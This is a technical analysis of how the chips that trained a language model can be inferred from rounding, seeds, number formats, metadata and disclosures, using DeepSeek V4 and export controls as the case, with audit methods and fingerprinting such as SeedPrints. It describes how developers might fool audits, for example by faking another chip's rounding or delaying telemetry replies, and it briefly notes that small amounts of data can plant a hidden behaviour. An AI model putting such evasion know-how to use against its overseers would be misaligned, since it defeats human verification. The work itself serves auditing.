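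Schlögl and colleagues found that an apparent difference between chips can come from software. They used a version of Google's TensorFlow that prepares a plan for the calculation and then carries it out. Each plan gave identical results on all three local machines. For the larger networks, plans prepared on different machines gave different results, even when the same machine carried them out. The differences therefore came from how the software adapted its plan to each processor, not from the processors' arithmetic.

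The effects of software can easily be mistaken for those of the chip, as an example from Wimbauer and colleagues shows. They asked a small model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. A system with an A100 gave "No" a probability of 62%, while one with an H100 gave "Yes" a probability of 56%. But the two systems also used different serving programs and different attention software, so the GPU may not have caused the difference. On the H100, changing only the serving program raised the probability of "Yes" from 50% to 56%.

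Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, tested many more chips. They planned to encrypt models so that they would work only on approved hardware, with rounding errors as part of the key. On each GPU they ran the same short series of calculations and condensed the rounding error into a code that changes completely if a single bit of the error changes. The table below gives the results for eight of their GPUs, using a letter for each code and adding the number of active SMs.

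| GPU | Active SMs | PyTorch 1.13 with CUDA 11.7 | PyTorch 2.2.0 with CUDA 12.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 84 | A | B |
| A40 | 84 | A | B |
| RTX 3090 Ti | 84 | A | B |
| RTX 6000 Ada | 142 | C | D |
| L40S | 142 | C | D |
| RTX A4000 | 48 | E | F |
| RTX 4000 Ada | 48 | E | G |
| H100 NVL | 132 | H | I |

Every GPU's code changed with the software. The RTX A6000 produced three different codes across seven combinations of PyTorch and CUDA. An analyst who finds an unfamiliar code therefore can't tell whether it comes from a new chip or a new software version.

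Different GPUs can also share a code. The A40, a data-centre card, and the RTX 3090 Ti, a gaming card, have identical codes with both versions of the software. The GPUs that share a code in this table also have the same number of SMs, which suggests that the software divided the sums according to that number. The RTX A4000 and RTX 4000 Ada belong to different generations, but their codes differ only with the newer software. CUDA 11.7 came out before the RTX 4000 Ada, so it probably treated that card like the RTX A4000.

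Like the thread layout, rounding probably can't distinguish the H100 from the H800, because the two chips have the same arithmetic circuits and the same number of active SMs.

### Why the outputs don't reveal the training chip

Analysts run a released checkpoint on their own chip, so the rounding they measure can identify only that chip. If they query a paid service instead, they can identify at most the chip serving the model, which may not be the kind that trained it. DeepSeek, for example, could train a model on Blackwell chips and serve it on Huawei's, or the other way round.

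Knowing which chip serves a model could still be useful, because the export restrictions on a chip apply whatever its buyer does with it. But neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wimbauer and colleagues tested a Blackwell chip.

Rounding during training affects the finished weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* describes training the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same seed, the same data in the same order, and the same software, set to run deterministically. Repeated runs on one type of GPU produced identical weights, but the weights differed across all three types. These differences grew during training because each step started from the slightly different weights left by the previous one.

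V4-Flash's weights would therefore almost certainly have been different if DeepSeek had trained it on another chip. But an analyst couldn't tell from an individual weight that it came from a B200. To identify the chip, the analyst would need a reference run for each candidate, with the same data, code and seed, to see which one produced matching weights.

DePue could test 6 trillion combinations because regenerating starting values takes little compute. Testing a single guess about how DeepSeek trained V3 would mean repeating a run of 2.664 million chip-hours on data that DeepSeek hasn't published. Any mistake, such as putting two batches in the wrong order, would produce weights that don't match V3's.

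### Repeating a stretch of training

An auditor with the developer's records doesn't have to repeat the whole run. Suppose the auditor has two checkpoints saved ten steps apart, the text that the model read between them, the seeds and the exact software. The checkpoints must include the running averages that AdamW keeps for each weight as well as the weights themselves. The auditor can then do the following:

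1. Load the earlier checkpoint on a group of H800s and repeat the ten steps.
2. Load it again on a group of B200s and repeat the same steps.
3. Compare both results with the developer's later checkpoint, bit by bit.

If the B200s reproduce the later checkpoint exactly and the H800s don't, the developer almost certainly trained the model on B200s or chips that round the same way.

Repeating part of the training takes little compute. V3's training took about 180 chip-hours per billion tokens, so repeating a billion tokens would take less than 0.01% of the original run's chip-hours. Rebuilding the setup would be harder, because the auditor has to divide the work in the same way as the developer, who may have used thousands of GPUs.

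The test works only if training is repeatable, and Cankaya's experiments covered models that had already finished training. Some common training routines let threads add to a shared total in the order they finish, so even the developer's own chips wouldn't produce the same checkpoint twice. DeepSeek's V4 should be easier to test than most models, since its developers describe fixing the order of these sums.

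A match identifies the chips for one stretch only, so the auditor would want to check several, chosen at random after the developer has handed over the records. Cankaya gives a formula for audits of this kind. If a fraction p of the records is false and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a developer secretly did 10% of the training on restricted chips, checking 29 random stretches would give the auditor a 95% chance of catching it. For 1% of the training, the auditor would need to check 299. The length of the run doesn't matter, as long as it contains many more stretches than the auditor checks.

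Auditors may eventually be able to do this without having the chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40, L40S and H100. This involved feeding every possible 32-bit input to some of the GPUs' built-in functions and storing the answers, which took four gigabytes for one function. In a test on one attention block of a language model with 4 billion weights, the program reproduced all 71 million recorded values to the last bit. It also contains a description of Blackwell's tensor cores, but the reported tests cover only the four older chips, and only running a model. Someone would still have to add the calculations that training needs.

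A developer could use the same technique to cheat, by making a Blackwell chip imitate a Hopper chip's rounding throughout training. Cankaya expects imitation to multiply the amount of computation by at least ten on ordinary processors. An auditor can do that much extra computation for a few short stretches, but a developer would have to do it for the entire run.

### Audits that ignore the chip

Most research on checking training records aims to confirm that a developer used the data and methods it claims, not to identify the chips it used. Differences between chips interfere with that check, so researchers try to remove them or allow for them.

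*Optimistic Verifiable Training* describes a way to remove rounding differences between chips. The method is for a client who pays another company to train a model and later suspects that the company added harmful data or did less training than it promised. An auditor repeats the training, perhaps on a different type of GPU, and has to get exactly the same weights if the company was honest.

To make this possible, the company calculates in 64 bits and rounds the results to 32 bits after each layer of the model. The chips' results differ only in the last digits of the 64-bit numbers, so rounding nearly always removes the differences. It fails when a result is so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one chip rounds up and the other rounds down. The company logs which way it rounded in these close cases, and the auditor copies its choices.

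The method gave identical weights on all three types of GPU when the researchers trained an image network with 23 million weights and further trained GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million. The method made training take 20% to 40% longer for the company and 30% to 70% longer for the auditor.

The company and the auditor also save a short code for each checkpoint. If their final codes differ, they compare the codes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. This quickly finds the stretch of training where their results first differ, so a judge can settle the dispute by repeating only that stretch.

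The size of the rounding log is the main obstacle for large models. For GPT-2, the log took about 18 megabytes per 512-token step after compression. A log of V4-Flash's 32 trillion tokens would take more than a million terabytes, even if the much larger model needed no more space per token than GPT-2.

The log could also help to identify the chip, although the researchers designed it for the opposite purpose. An auditor using a different type of GPU from the company's needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, out of hundreds of millions of logged values. With the same type, the auditor should need none, so the number of corrections would show whether the auditor had picked the right chip. This works only if the rounding is fairly fine. When the researchers rounded more coarsely, the three types of GPU agreed without any corrections, so the log no longer contained any sign of the hardware.

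*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a check that takes less computation. The developer hands over a training transcript containing the data, the code and a series of checkpoints. The auditor then looks for signs that each checkpoint came from training on the data listed before it.

The main sign is that a model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never trained on. This advantage is usually greatest at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on the text, and then fades. Fabricated checkpoints don't show this pattern. In experiments with a version of GPT-2, the tests detected checkpoints that the researchers had made by blending two real ones, and could detect when the developer had left out as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used.

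Checking 1% of the data in this way adds as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run, not counting repeats of any stretches that look suspicious. The tests can also miss things, such as small amounts of extra data, which might be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in the model.

These tests can't detect a false statement about the hardware. A developer could hand over a genuine transcript, change only the name of the chip and pass, because a model would learn the text in the same way on a Hopper as on a Blackwell. Rerunning a suspicious stretch of training wouldn't necessarily help either. Choi and colleagues accept a rerun if its result is close enough to the developer's checkpoint, with a tolerance set to allow for hardware noise. A tolerance that wide could accept the result from either chip. To identify the chip, an auditor would have to require an exact match.

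The proposed method for choosing the seed could also affect chip readings. The seed would be calculated from the training data and passed to a publicly agreed random generator, to stop a developer from picking convenient starting values. An auditor then wouldn't have to search for the seed. But if the generator gave the same numbers in the same order on every chip, the starting values would contain no trace of the hardware.

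### Measuring chips while they work

A more direct approach is to monitor the chips during training. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out that even the H100 has no tamper-proof record of its own use, and that whoever controls the computer can reset or forge its counters. They propose inferring how busy a GPU is from how quickly it solves puzzles.

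An inspector sends the GPU a puzzle containing a fresh random number, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and times the reply. The proposal has four kinds of test:

- a search for a number that meets some condition, which keeps thousands of threads busy at once;
- a chain of calculations that the GPU has to do one after another;
- large matrix multiplications, which are slow without tensor cores;
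- a test of whether certain data are in the GPU's own fast memory.

If the GPU is also training a model, it has less capacity left for the puzzles and answers more slowly. The inspector compares the average response time over many rounds with a limit. The researchers focus on the hardest case, in which the inspector can trust neither the GPU nor the computer that controls it. They present the measurements as indications of use rather than proof. The puzzles also use a lot of power.

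The response times could give some information about the type of chip, because a Blackwell GPU can multiply matrices much faster than a Hopper. An answer that came too quickly for a Hopper would show that a claim to be using one was false, but an operator could make a Blackwell look like a Hopper by delaying its answers.

The method also reveals nothing about models that already exist, because it measures only what a GPU is doing during the test. And it requires the owner to connect the GPU to the inspector's system, which a company with smuggled chips would have good reason to avoid.

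## Number formats and software as evidence of hardware

Anyone who opens a checkpoint can see its number format, whereas starting values and rounding differences take a lot of work to analyse. Most developers also publish some code and a technical report. The format, code and report can all point to a type of chip. But an analyst has to treat this evidence with more caution, because developers choose formats and software for many reasons, and other people can change both after release.

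### Four low-precision formats

A low-precision number has a sign bit, a few exponent bits that set its size, and a few mantissa bits that set its finer detail. E4M3, the most common kind of FP8, has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. FP4 normally uses E2M1, which can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

Most weights are much smaller than 0.5, so the software divides them by a scale before rounding and multiplies by the same scale when it uses them. The formats differ mainly in how precisely they store the scale and how many numbers share it. MXFP8 and MXFP4 belong to a standard from the Open Compute Project, an industry group whose members include Nvidia and AMD. NVFP4 is Nvidia's own format.

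| Format | Bits per number | Numbers sharing a scale | Type of scale | Bits per number, with block scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 8 | Developer's choice, up to a whole matrix | Developer's choice, often 32-bit | Slightly over 8 |
| MXFP8 | 8 | 32 | Power of two, 8 bits | 8.25 |
| MXFP4 | 4 | 32 | Power of two, 8 bits | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | 4 | 16 | FP8, plus one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix | 4.5 |

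A chip runs a format natively if it has circuits that multiply numbers in that format directly.

| Chip | FP8 | MXFP8 | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI250 | No | No | No | No |
| AMD MI300X | Yes | No | No | No |
| AMD MI350X and MI355X | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AMD MI455X | Yes | Yes | Yes | A similar format |
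| Huawei Ascend 910C | No | No | No | No |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The Nvidia rows are based on Nvidia's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* and on the list of Blackwell's formats in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details efficiency of the NVFP4 format for LLM training*. AMD dates FP8 support to its MI300 generation and MX support to its MI350 generation. The Huawei rows follow the chip roadmap Huawei presented in September 2025, which also included its own formats.

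NVFP4 is the only one of the four that points clearly to Blackwell, but it is becoming less distinctive. In its white paper on the MI455X, AMD describes MXFP4 with blocks of 16 and a "fractional" scale, which is very close to NVFP4. *MXCode* (2026) describes another variant with blocks of 16, whose scales have the same precision as NVFP4's but a wider range. The official standard, last revised in October 2026, still defines MXFP4 only with blocks of 32 and power-of-two scales.

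### Rounding one block of weights

Suppose that the largest weight in a block is 0.0350, and that the block also contains 0.0198, −0.0185 and 0.0031.

*Simulation of Custom-Precision OCP MX Block Floating-Point Formats and Arithmetic* (2026) gives the standard's rule for choosing an MXFP4 scale. The software finds the largest power of two that doesn't exceed the largest weight and divides it by 4, the largest power of two that FP4 can represent. Here that is 1/32 divided by 4, so the scale is 1/128, or 0.0078125. Dividing 0.0198 by this scale gives 2.53, which rounds to 3, so the stored weight is 3/128, or 0.0234.

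For NVFP4, the software can instead divide the largest weight by 6, the largest value FP4 can hold. This is the usual version of a formula in *Is Finer Better?* (2026). Here that gives a scale of 0.00583. FP8 stores numbers this small only in steps of 1/512, which are coarse compared with the numbers themselves, so NVFP4 uses a scale for the whole matrix to move the block scales into a range where FP8 is more precise. With a matrix scale of 1/1,024, the block's scale becomes 5.97, which FP8 rounds to 6. The two scales multiply to 6/1,024, or about 0.00586.

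| Original weight | MXFP4: FP4 value | MXFP4: result | NVFP4: FP4 value | NVFP4: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0350 | 4 | 0.0313 | 6 | 0.0352 |
| 0.0198 | 3 | 0.0234 | 3 | 0.0176 |
| −0.0185 | −2 | −0.0156 | −3 | −0.0176 |
| 0.0031 | 0.5 | 0.0039 | 0.5 | 0.0029 |

NVFP4 comes closer to the original for all four weights, because its scale fits the block better.

The results also reveal the format. Within a block, every weight is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 or 12 times half the scale, with either sign. An analyst can therefore look along a row of weights for where the scale changes. In MXFP4 it can change only every 32 weights, and only by a power of two. In NVFP4 it can change every 16 weights, and by factors such as 1.5.

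Usually nobody needs to infer the format from the step pattern, because the file names the format and stores the scales separately. *Golden Ruler* (2026) points out that the 4-bit patterns are identical in MXFP4 and NVFP4, so they wouldn't be enough on their own. The step pattern becomes useful when someone has converted the file. For example, BF16 can hold every weight in the MXFP4 column exactly, so saving the model in BF16 would change the label but preserve the pattern.

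Some conversions between number formats are lossless. *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 NVFP4* (2026), which a user posted on Hugging Face, converts the MXFP4 weights of an updated V4-Flash to NVFP4 so that they run on Blackwell's NVFP4 circuits. In one part of the model, all 603,979,776 blocks were converted with zero error. This works because FP8 can store powers of two exactly, so one MXFP4 block can become two NVFP4 blocks with the same scale.

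An analyst could probably spot such a conversion because its block scales would differ only by powers of two and would come in identical pairs, while weights rounded directly to NVFP4 would have many other scales. An analyst can therefore learn something about a file's history from its format, even when the format provides no evidence about the training chip.

### From the format to the chip

An FP4 checkpoint from a Chinese developer might look like a sign of Blackwell, since Hopper has no FP4 circuits. But that conclusion depends on several assumptions:

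- the developer trained the model in the format of the released file;
- training in that format requires special circuits;
- only Blackwell has those circuits;
- the developer didn't choose the format for the chips that would run the finished model.

None of these signs is reliable, partly because anyone can convert a model to another number format after training. Nvidia converted DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model based on V3, from FP8 to NVFP4, and its accuracy on key language tasks fell by 1% or less. DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s, so anyone who took the NVFP4 file as a sign of Blackwell training would have identified the wrong chip generation.

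DeepSeek did the rounding for V4 itself. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, it introduced MXFP4 during post-training so that the model could adapt to the coarser numbers. The FP4 weights are therefore no evidence of which chips DeepSeek used for pre-training.

Even in post-training, most of the arithmetic that changed the weights didn't need FP4 circuits, because the software first converted the rounded weights back to FP8. FP8 has two more exponent bits than FP4, which leaves room to absorb the MXFP4 scales. Each of DeepSeek's FP8 blocks is 128 × 128 weights, so it contains 512 MXFP4 blocks, each with its own scale. The conversion is exact as long as the largest of those scales is at most 16,384 times the smallest, and DeepSeek checked that its weights stayed within this limit.

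One detail in *DeepSeek-V4* does point towards newer chips. The paper describes multiplying numbers "entirely in FP4" in the part of the model that selects which earlier text to use. Hopper chips would gain little speed from this because they would have to convert the numbers to another format first. But the stated purpose was to make the finished model faster, so the detail is better evidence about the chips DeepSeek expected to run V4 on than about those that trained it.

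Software can also imitate a number format on a chip that lacks circuits for it. The MI250, which AMD announced in 2021, supports neither FP4 nor FP8, yet *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* reports running the original checkpoint on four of these accelerators. In one version, the software doubled each FP4 value to get a whole number, so that 0.5 became 1 and 6 became 12, and then used the chip's circuits for 8-bit whole numbers. The final system produced about 89 tokens a second for one user and 1,327 a second for 64 users at once.

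An early version ran at about 60 tokens a second but gave wrong results, partly because it put blocks of output in the wrong order. The first corrected version ran at only about 15. Still, the project shows that V4-Flash's format doesn't require Nvidia chips, or even chips from the second half of this decade.

Researchers have shown on Huawei's chips that training in an imitated format is also possible, but a company has little reason to do it at full scale, because it would get FP4's rounding errors without its speed. Nvidia has published a recipe for pre-training directly in NVFP4 on Blackwell, whose main attraction is faster training. A technical report that described pre-training a large model in NVFP4 would be fairly good evidence of Blackwell, at least until chips like the MI455X are common. NVFP4 weights in a finished file are much weaker evidence.

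V4 uses MXFP4, which runs natively on AMD's MI350 series and Huawei's Ascend 950 as well as Nvidia's Blackwell. Hugging Face cites reports that V4's paid service runs on the Ascend 950. DeepSeek therefore had a good reason to choose MXFP4 over the more accurate NVFP4 even if it did all its training on Blackwell.

### DeepSeek's earlier formats

Inferring the chip from the number format would have worked better for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek trained it largely in FP8, which suggests Hopper or newer chips, because Nvidia's previous generation had no FP8 circuits. DeepSeek did use Hopper chips, specifically H800s. But the same FP8 weights could equally have come from Blackwell chips or AMD's MI300X.

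DeepSeek-V3.1, released in August 2025, shows how a number format can mislead. DeepSeek kept the weights in FP8 but restricted their scales to powers of two, a scheme it called UE8M0. In a comment on its announcement, the company said the format was for a new generation of Chinese chips due out soon. Those chips weren't yet available, so the remark doesn't show that DeepSeek had trained V3.1 on Chinese chips.

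The MX standard also uses UE8M0 scales, and Blackwell supports them. DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's published library for multiplying matrices, requires these scales on Blackwell but uses ordinary 32-bit scales on Hopper. So without other evidence, an analyst can't tell whether a company that uses UE8M0 is preparing for Huawei's next chip, for Blackwell, or for both.

### Code, metadata and configuration files

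For its survey of 4,000 popular models, Hugging Face searched model descriptions, code repositories and papers for words associated with each chip maker. "CUDA" counted as strong evidence of Nvidia, "ROCm" of AMD, and "Ascend" or "CANN" of Huawei. When these terms were missing, the researchers had a language model judge weaker clues. They found signs of Nvidia for 1,581 of the 3,876 models in their count.

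A search like this is quick and anyone can repeat it, but the words it finds often have little to do with training. A model's description usually includes sample code for users, which may send the model to a "cuda" device because most users have Nvidia GPUs. PyTorch also calls AMD's GPUs "cuda" devices so that programs written for Nvidia work without changes. The survey may therefore overstate Nvidia's share.

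Some files record the device more directly. PyTorch's older checkpoint format labels each block of numbers with where it was stored when the software saved it, such as "cuda:0" for the first GPU, "npu:0" for a Huawei chip or "cpu" for ordinary memory. A short script can list these labels without loading the model. But the labels describe the last machine to save the file, and many developers move the weights to ordinary memory before saving. V4-Flash's checkpoint uses a newer format, safetensors, which has no such labels.

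Configuration files usually give the number format and block size, and sometimes the version of the software that wrote them. A developer can edit the stated format or version with a text editor. An analyst can check the format against the weights, but not the software version.

Accurate metadata can also mislead. AMD's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-MXFP4*, a converted version of V4-Pro, lists AMD's MI350 and MI355 chips, its ROCm software and PyTorch 2.9.1. These are the hardware and software for converting and running the model, but someone who didn't know the file's history might conclude that DeepSeek had trained V4-Pro on AMD chips.

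Published kernels, the low-level programs that run on a chip, can reveal more because they often depend on features of one generation. Nvidia's compiler labels Hopper "sm_90" and the Blackwell B200 and GB200 "sm_100". If a kernel uses instructions that exist only on sm_100, its author was writing for Blackwell and probably had a Blackwell chip to test it on. An analyst can check for such instructions by trying to compile the kernel for older chips.

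*DeepSeek-V4* describes kernels that give clues about the hardware. One lets several streaming multiprocessors exchange data directly through distributed shared memory, a feature that Nvidia introduced with Hopper. The developers also checked their kernels against handwritten CUDA versions, aiming for outputs that matched bit for bit. They were clearly using recent Nvidia GPUs, but these details fit Hopper as well as Blackwell.

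*DeepSeek-V4* reports that a scheme the developers tested on both Nvidia and Huawei chips made the model run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in ordinary use. The tests involved running models, including to generate answers during post-training, so they don't show that either company's chips did the pre-training.

Outsiders also write some of the software. On the day DeepSeek released V4, LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) announced open-source programs to run the model and train it further, with support for its FP4 weights. An analyst who finds Blackwell code for a Chinese model should first check who contributed it. Even if the developer wrote the code, a single rented GPU would have been enough to test it.

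### What developers and documents disclose

A plain statement in a technical report can identify the chips that trained a model, which starting values can't do. So far, such statements have agreed with the chip readings for all 24 models that Unemployment Labs could compare.

That record may not hold for restricted chips. Most of the developers behind those 24 models had little reason to lie, but a company with smuggled Blackwells would have a strong one. The readings also can't verify some details, such as DeepSeek's statement that it used the H800 for V3 rather than another Hopper chip.

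Vague statements are harder to test. According to Unemployment Labs, Meituan attributes LongCat-2.0 to "AI ASIC superpods", which doesn't identify the chip or its maker. The weights lack an Nvidia pattern, which is consistent with this description, but a model can lack a pattern for other reasons.

Technical reports sometimes give clues about hardware that their writers may not have intended. *DeepSeek-V4* sets a goal of bit-for-bit identical results across pre-training, post-training and inference. Different makers' chips generally round differently, so this goal would be hard to meet if the work moved between Nvidia and Huawei chips. This is weak evidence against a training run that heavily mixed the two. But DeepSeek may have meant only that results should match on the same type of chip.

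Job advertisements are another public source. Epoch AI takes mentions of other chip lines in ByteDance's advertisements as clear evidence that the company was exploring them, but cautions that such postings don't show how many chips a company has or what it uses them for.

Documents from a supplier can be much stronger evidence. On 28 January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Nvidia's help to DeepSeek. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reported the letter, which drew on records the committee had obtained. Moolenaar attributed the performance of DeepSeek's R1 model to what Nvidia called "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for the H800. Nvidia had also proposed offering DeepSeek's technology to businesses as a finished product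 for Nvidia hardware.

This is good evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, because it comes from Nvidia, which made them, and supports what DeepSeek had already disclosed. Moolenaar was making a political case, so the underlying records are more trustworthy than his letter's interpretation of them. The records concern an earlier model and a chip that Nvidia designed to be legal to sell in China, so they can't show that DeepSeek later used Blackwell, although similar records from 2025 and 2026 might.

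### Comparing the evidence with starting values

When number formats or software traces disagree with starting values about which chip initialised a model, the starting values should usually count for more. For example, the metadata in AMD's version of V4-Pro names AMD chips, and AMD's software has processed its expert weights, but AMD left the embedding table at its original precision. Any starting values that survived in that table should still give the same reading as DeepSeek's own file.

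A number format should carry almost no weight in deciding whether a model was trained on Hopper or Blackwell chips, unless the developer also describes training in that format. Metadata should carry little more, because it describes the last machine to handle the file. A kernel that runs only on Blackwell is fairly strong evidence that its author had access to a Blackwell chip, but weak evidence about the hardware used in any particular training run.

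Disclosures and internal records can matter more than starting values in determining which chips trained a model. A developer's signed statement that it used Blackwell would be persuasive because it would be against the developer's interest. A claim that it used only Huawei chips would need support from logs or purchase records, particularly if the starting values matched Blackwell.

If a developer has published its training code, the analyst can also use it to narrow the seed search to far fewer thread layouts. A match is then more convincing because it follows from the developer's own account of how it built the model.

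## Why traces are hard to remove, and when none exist

A developer who wants to hide which chips it used can either erase the traces from the finished model or avoid leaving any. Erasing them is hard without knowing what analysts will look for. Avoiding them is easier, and some developers leave none without trying, so a lack of traces is weak evidence about which chips trained a model.

### The argument that removal is hard

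Five premises support the claim that a developer can't reliably clean a finished model:

1. The remnants of the starting values are spread over very many weights.
2. A model carries several independent kinds of trace.
3. A developer can't test for a method that nobody has published.
4. Weights that someone has altered can look abnormal.
5. Nobody can recall copies of a released model.

Spreading matters because even very faint remnants add up across many weights. V4-Flash has 284 billion weights, so a correlation of only 0.0001 with their starting values would give about 53 sigma if an analyst could use all of them. But this helps only an analyst who already knows the seed. Searching for an unknown seed takes too much computation unless the remnants are strong, and strong remnants survive in only a small part of the model. The 469 rows that DePue chose from V4-Flash probably hold less than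 0.001% of its weights. An analyst might still learn the seed from a related model. For example, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro share a seed, so removing the strong remnants from one would not have hidden the seed while the other kept them.

The variety of traces is mainly a problem for a developer facing an auditor, who would have to make rounding differences, training code, logs and invoices all fit the same false account. An outsider has much less evidence, because they can't read the rounding during training without the developer's records, and number formats barely separate Hopper from Blackwell. If the starting values were gone, little else in the file would point to a chip. The traces within the starting values also aren't independent. The order of the numbers and their last digits come from the same brief step, so changing one can easily affect the other.

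DeepSeek couldn't have checked V4 against DePue's method, which appeared more than six months after the model. But PyTorch users had complained publicly for years that random numbers differed between GPUs, and a company with DeepSeek's knowledge of GPU software could have worked out the rest of the method.

A developer could also disturb traces it doesn't know about by altering the model broadly, but this would lower the model's quality. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) measured this loss for a fingerprint, a pattern in the weights that links a model to others descended from it. In a small network, weakening the fingerprint to the level found in unrelated models reduced performance by 1.5%, and getting reliably below that level reduced it by 12%. A company that feared sanctions might well accept a loss of 1.5%. The experiment tested one kind of attack on one kind of network,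 and the fingerprint revealed a model's descent rather than the chip used to train it, so the loss from hiding a chip could be larger or smaller.

Altered weights can stand out because untouched ones follow regular statistics. In OLMoE, for instance, the lengths of the 250 unused rows varied almost exactly as much as those of random rows should, and a careless change would probably have disrupted this pattern. But an abnormality doesn't identify a chip or prove that anyone was hiding something. Developers also change weights for ordinary reasons, such as adding tokens, compressing a file or merging two models.

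The hardest premise to dispute is that copies let analysts try future methods on today's files. But copies preserve only what a file contained at release, so they lack any trace the developer had already removed.

### DeepSeek V4 as a test

In February 2026, two months before V4's release, Reuters reported that US officials expected DeepSeek to remove the signs that it had used American chips. In November, Unemployment Labs could still detect traces of Blackwell chips in both versions of V4, and a B300 reproduced 445 rows of V4-Flash bit for bit. DeepSeek can't have altered those rows, or they would no longer match.

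This rules out a thorough cleaning of the model, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek tried to clean it and failed. DeepSeek may never have tried, or it may have removed something else, since the official didn't say what the indicators were. It may also not have known that the order of the starting values depended on the chip. The February reports gave DeepSeek a general warning that the US government was looking for signs of American hardware, but nothing public at the time described this sign.

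V4 therefore supports the premise that developers overlook traces nobody has told them about. But neither V4 nor the other four models whose traces point to Blackwell provide evidence about what a developer could do after reading DePue's report, because developers had released all five by the time it appeared.

The first test will come from models that were already in training on 12 November 2026 and are released to the public later. Their developers can no longer change how those models started without restarting training, so a developer who wants to hide the chip has to try to remove its trace. If such a model is still identified as Blackwell-trained, that will be some evidence that removal is hard. If no trace is found, the result will be ambiguous, because nobody outside the company will know whether there ever was one.

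### SeedPrints

Researchers who study stolen models have tested more directly how long a model's patterns last. They usually want to know whether one model is a modified copy of another. Tong and colleagues designed SeedPrints to trace a model back to its random starting values.

An untrained model built like Meta's Llama 2 received 10,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Although neither its weights nor the text had any meaning, the model favoured certain tokens, with about 20% of the tokens accounting for its predictions on 80% of the sequences. A different seed produced a different set of favoured tokens.

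Training changes these preferences almost completely. For each favoured token, the researchers ranked the random sequences by the probability the model gave that token of coming next, then compared the rankings from before and after training. The correlation was only about 0.006, where 1 means identical rankings. But it stayed above the level for unrelated rankings, and it levelled off as training continued instead of falling to zero.

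SeedPrints turns this faint agreement into a test of whether two models are related:

1. Give both models the same random inputs. These are random vectors and not real tokens, so that neither model can recall a passage it has memorised.
2. For each model, find the outputs with the lowest average scores, and keep those that appear on both models' lists. The researchers chose the lowest scores because training disturbs them less than the highest.
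3. For each of these outputs, calculate how closely the two models agree in ranking the inputs.
4. Compare the results with those from pure random numbers. The models count as related if the p-value, the probability of agreement this strong by chance, is below 0.01.

The researchers trained four models on the same web text in the same order, changing only the seed that set the starting values. When they compared each trained model with its own untrained version, using the last internal state, the p-values ranged from 0.003 down to 0.0000000004. Comparisons with the starting values of a different seed never gave a p-value below 0.035. The older fingerprints they tried couldn't tell the seeds apart.

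SeedPrints still recognised one of the models after further training on children's stories and, in a separate experiment, on computer code. All the older methods failed in the code experiment, apparently because they were partly measuring how similar the training texts were.

A larger-scale test compared Llama-2-7B with five models that other developers had made from it. The last column below gives the similarity of all the weights taken together, one of the older fingerprints. Its threshold for calling two models related is 0.8.

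| Model | Tokens of further training | SeedPrints p-value | Similarity of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.998 |
| Vicuna-1.5 | 370 million | 10⁻⁹⁶ | 0.999 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1.000 |
| Meditron | 48 billion | 0.0005 | 1.000 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.002 | 0.686 |

SeedPrints identified all five, but its results were far weaker for the two models with the most further training. A p-value of 0.002 means that about one unrelated pair in 500 would score as well by chance. An investigator comparing a suspect model with hundreds of possible parents would need stronger evidence.

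The researchers also tested SeedPrints on 58 models, including fine-tuned, compressed, merged and distilled versions of six model families. (A distilled model learns from another model's outputs.) Given one related pair and one unrelated pair, SeedPrints ranked the related pair higher 99.2% of the time. Two older fingerprints did slightly better, at 99.4% and 99.5%. SeedPrints' advantage is therefore its link to the seed, not greater resistance to later changes.

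Llama-2-7B had finished its main training before anyone modified it, so its descendants could resemble it because of what it had learned. The comparisons with untrained models are more relevant to chip readings, because only the starting values can explain those matches. The version that Tong and colleagues published at the 2026 ICLR conference also reports that the biases remained detectable through large-scale pre-training.

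The models in the SeedPrints experiments may have had no chip trace. For a given seed, the favoured tokens were the same on different types of GPU. If each GPU had laid out the starting values in its own order, the same seed should have produced very different models. The software therefore probably generated the values in a way that didn't depend on the GPU. An analyst could connect such a model to its seed without learning anything about its hardware.

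### Fine-tuning, compression and merging

Fingerprints in the weights usually survive the changes developers commonly make to a finished model. Thakur and Khoury modified small versions of GPT-2, with about 30 million weights each, and compared corresponding parts of the modified and original models. They gave each pair a score, with 1 for identical models and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Second model | Average score |
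|---|---|
| Original with its weights rounded to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 |
| Original with a small fine-tuning update merged in | 0.998 |
| Original after further training | 0.980 |
| Original with 30% to 70% of its weights removed | 0.937 |
| Model trained separately to copy the original's answers | 0.002 |
| Unrelated model | 0.003 |

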